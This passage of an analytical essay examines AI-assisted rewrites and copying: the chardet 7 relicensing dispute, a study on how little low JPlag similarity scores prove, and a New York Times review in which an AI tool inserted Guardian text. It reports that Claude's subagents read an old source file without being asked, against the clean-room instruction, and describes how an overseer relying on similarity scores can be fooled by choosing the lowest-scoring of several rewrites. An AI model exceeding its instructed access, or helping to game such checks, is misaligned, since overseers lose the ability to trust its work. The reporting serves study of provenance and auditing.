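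In *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard reports results from JPlag, a tool that compares code after stripping out names and formatting. The maximum similarity between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 was 1.30%. JPlag found three matches totalling 47 tokens: a block of import statements, the setup for a command-line tool, and two unrelated lists of short values. The average similarity was 0.04%, but this figure is much less informative. Version 6.0.0 kept the detection code from 5.2.0, but Blanchard had also added a lot of other code, so the average similarity between those versions was only 3.3%, while the maximum was 80%.

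Blanchard published the transcripts of every session, so the process is unusually well documented. He had told Claude not to look at the existing chardet code and to start from an empty repository. On the first day, a subagent (a second agent that Claude starts for part of a task) tried to list the old project's files, and Blanchard refused permission. He then directed Claude to three old files, saying that he had written almost all of their contents. Two days after Claude had finished the detection engine, its subagents read all 567 lines of another old file, universaldetector.py, without being asked. Blanchard calls this the biggest exposure, but says Claude never opened the files containing the core detection methods.

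The transcripts therefore show that Blanchard's first account, that he had started "with no access to the old source tree", was inaccurate. They also support part of his defence, because the engine already existed when universaldetector.py was read, so that reading couldn't have shaped it.

Token comparisons can't show what Claude remembered of the old code. Blanchard says that code was in Claude's training data, and he had Claude describe the library from memory. Claude explained the overall design in detail but left out several components and invented names for states that are only numbered in the code. These errors suggest that Claude couldn't recite the source reliably, but it could still have reused the design, which token comparisons aren't built to detect.

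Blanchard answers that the designs differ. The old library runs many detectors in parallel, each keeping its own confidence score, while the new one passes the text through 12 stages that eliminate candidates. He also compares the new version with encoding detectors from Google, IBM and a Firefox developer, and finds that they share its basic techniques. If he is right, any two detectors will have much in common because they do the same task. Blanchard has an interest in this conclusion, but he has published enough for others to check it.

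Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, tested how much a low JPlag score proves, without taking a side on chardet. They gave three coding agents the original source of six Python projects and had each agent rewrite every project from the ground up three times, producing 54 rewrites. Of these, 42 averaged below 25% similarity to the original, and 34 of those 42 also passed tests comparing their behaviour with the original's. Rewrites of different projects scored up to 10.5% against each other, and 22 rewrites scored no higher than that against their own source, so an overseer with only these scores couldn't have told those 22 from unrelated code.

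The scores also varied widely between identical runs. On a project called Algo, Claude's three rewrites scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. For every combination of agent and project, at least one of the three runs scored below 25%. Someone who wanted a low score could therefore run the agent several times and publish the lowest-scoring version. For this reason, Moumoula and colleagues recommend asking how many versions someone generated and how they chose the one they published.

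Moumoula and colleagues next looked for traces that survive a rewrite, such as the names of outside libraries, unusual constants and settings. Rewrites kept about 48% of these details on average, whereas unrelated projects contained only 13%. For a fairer comparison, one of the researchers wrote a new implementation of each project from a specification, without copying the original. On a similar measure, these implementations contained 49.7% of the original's details, compared with 44.5% for the rewrites. Programs that do the same job can share such details without copying. Any program that swaps faces in a video, for example, will probably use the same few image libraries. There was only one new implementation per project, and the researcher expanded these implementations after seeing early results, so the experiment doesn't rule out a better signal of copying.

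These results weaken Blanchard's claim that measurement can replace a clean room, but one comparison favours him. None of the 69 rewrites in the study had an average similarity below 1.8%, while chardet's maximum was 1.30%. The projects differ too much in size and purpose for an exact comparison, and a lower score from a different project doesn't prove independence. Still, it would be wrong to treat his figure as typical of rewrites made with the original open.

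Whether chardet 7 is legally a derivative work is a separate question. In *The relicensing of chardet*, Corbet (2026) points out that translating the library into another programming language, Lisp, would produce code with low similarity to the original, yet most people would consider it derived. Richard Fontana, who helped write version 3 of the LGPL, sees no basis for requiring chardet 7 to use that licence, noting that nobody has identified protected material from the old versions in the new one.

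Other projects have been cautious. Beasley (2026), who packages chardet for the Linux distribution Fedora, said he could keep it at version 6.0.0 for quite a while. In July, maintainers of Yocto, a project for building custom Linux systems, rejected an upgrade proposed in *python3-chardet* (Anavi, 2026), and one of them cited the licence dispute. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, posting as bkuhn, has announced a detailed analysis that he expects to take a long time. Blanchard has since moved the library to 0BSD, an even more permissive licence, which partly addresses doubts about whether anyone can own AI-generated code but doesn't answer Pilgrim's objection.

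### The New York Times book review

On 6 January 2026, the New York Times published a review of Jean-Baptiste Andrea's novel *Watching Over Her*, written by the novelist and journalist Alex Preston. The Guardian had published Christobel Kent's review of the same book the previous August. In late March, a reader told the Times that the two reviews were similar, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use*.

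The matching passages are strong evidence of copying. Both reviews called a character lazy and Machiavellian, in that order, differing only by a comma. Both also ended by calling the book a love song to "a country of contradictions", as FlowingData's *Writer uses AI in New York Times book review* (2026) shows by quoting the Guardian's report. Any two reviewers would mention the same characters and setting, but they could describe them in many ways. Kavanagh (2026) reports in *A New York Times critic used AI to write his review* that the overlap extended to full paragraphs.

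Preston admitted using AI. According to the Times editors' note, which Lee reproduces in *A clear violation*, an AI tool had put material from the Guardian review into Preston's draft, and he had failed to identify and remove it. The newspaper said that both his reliance on AI and the unattributed material violated its standards, and it stopped working with him. Preston said he hadn't used AI in his earlier reviews for the Times, and the newspaper found no problems in them. He told the Guardian that he was "hugely embarrassed" and had made a huge mistake.

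The two texts were enough to establish copying, but not how the Guardian's words reached the tool. It may have found the review online, Preston may have given it the text, or the model may have learned it in training. The prompt and a log of the tool's searches would distinguish these possibilities and help divide responsibility. If the tool searched the web and inserted the sentences without a citation, Preston may not have known where they came from. If he pasted in the Guardian review and asked for help with his own, he had much more reason to check the draft for the Guardian's wording. Either way, he presented the work as his own, so the newspaper didn't need to know how the tool got the text before correcting the record.

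The source was also easy to find once someone looked, because the obvious place to check was the small number of other reviews of the same recent novel. Nobody appears to have told the Times about the resemblance until a reader did, nearly three months after publication.

### Access and evidence compared

| Case | Route of access | Did the output suffice? | Record that would settle the question |
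|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős claims, October 2025 | GPT-5 found published papers by searching | Yes, once people read the papers | The search results, with the papers' authors and dates |
| OpenAI's manuscripts | Training, and possibly material opened during the task | No, and nobody seems to have reported an earlier proof | Full prompts, reasoning and searches, together with an expert literature search |
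| Anthropic's enzyme system | Mestre suspects training on his group's chats, which Anthropic denies | No, because both groups studied the same natural system | Training data, logs of access to user chats, and the agents' prompts |
| chardet 7.0.0 | Training, and old files opened during the rewrite | No, because low similarity is compatible with access | The transcripts settle what Claude opened, but a rerun with a model never trained on chardet would be needed to test the role of memory |
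| New York Times review | A search, the prompt or training | Yes for copying, but not for the route | The prompt and the tool's search log |
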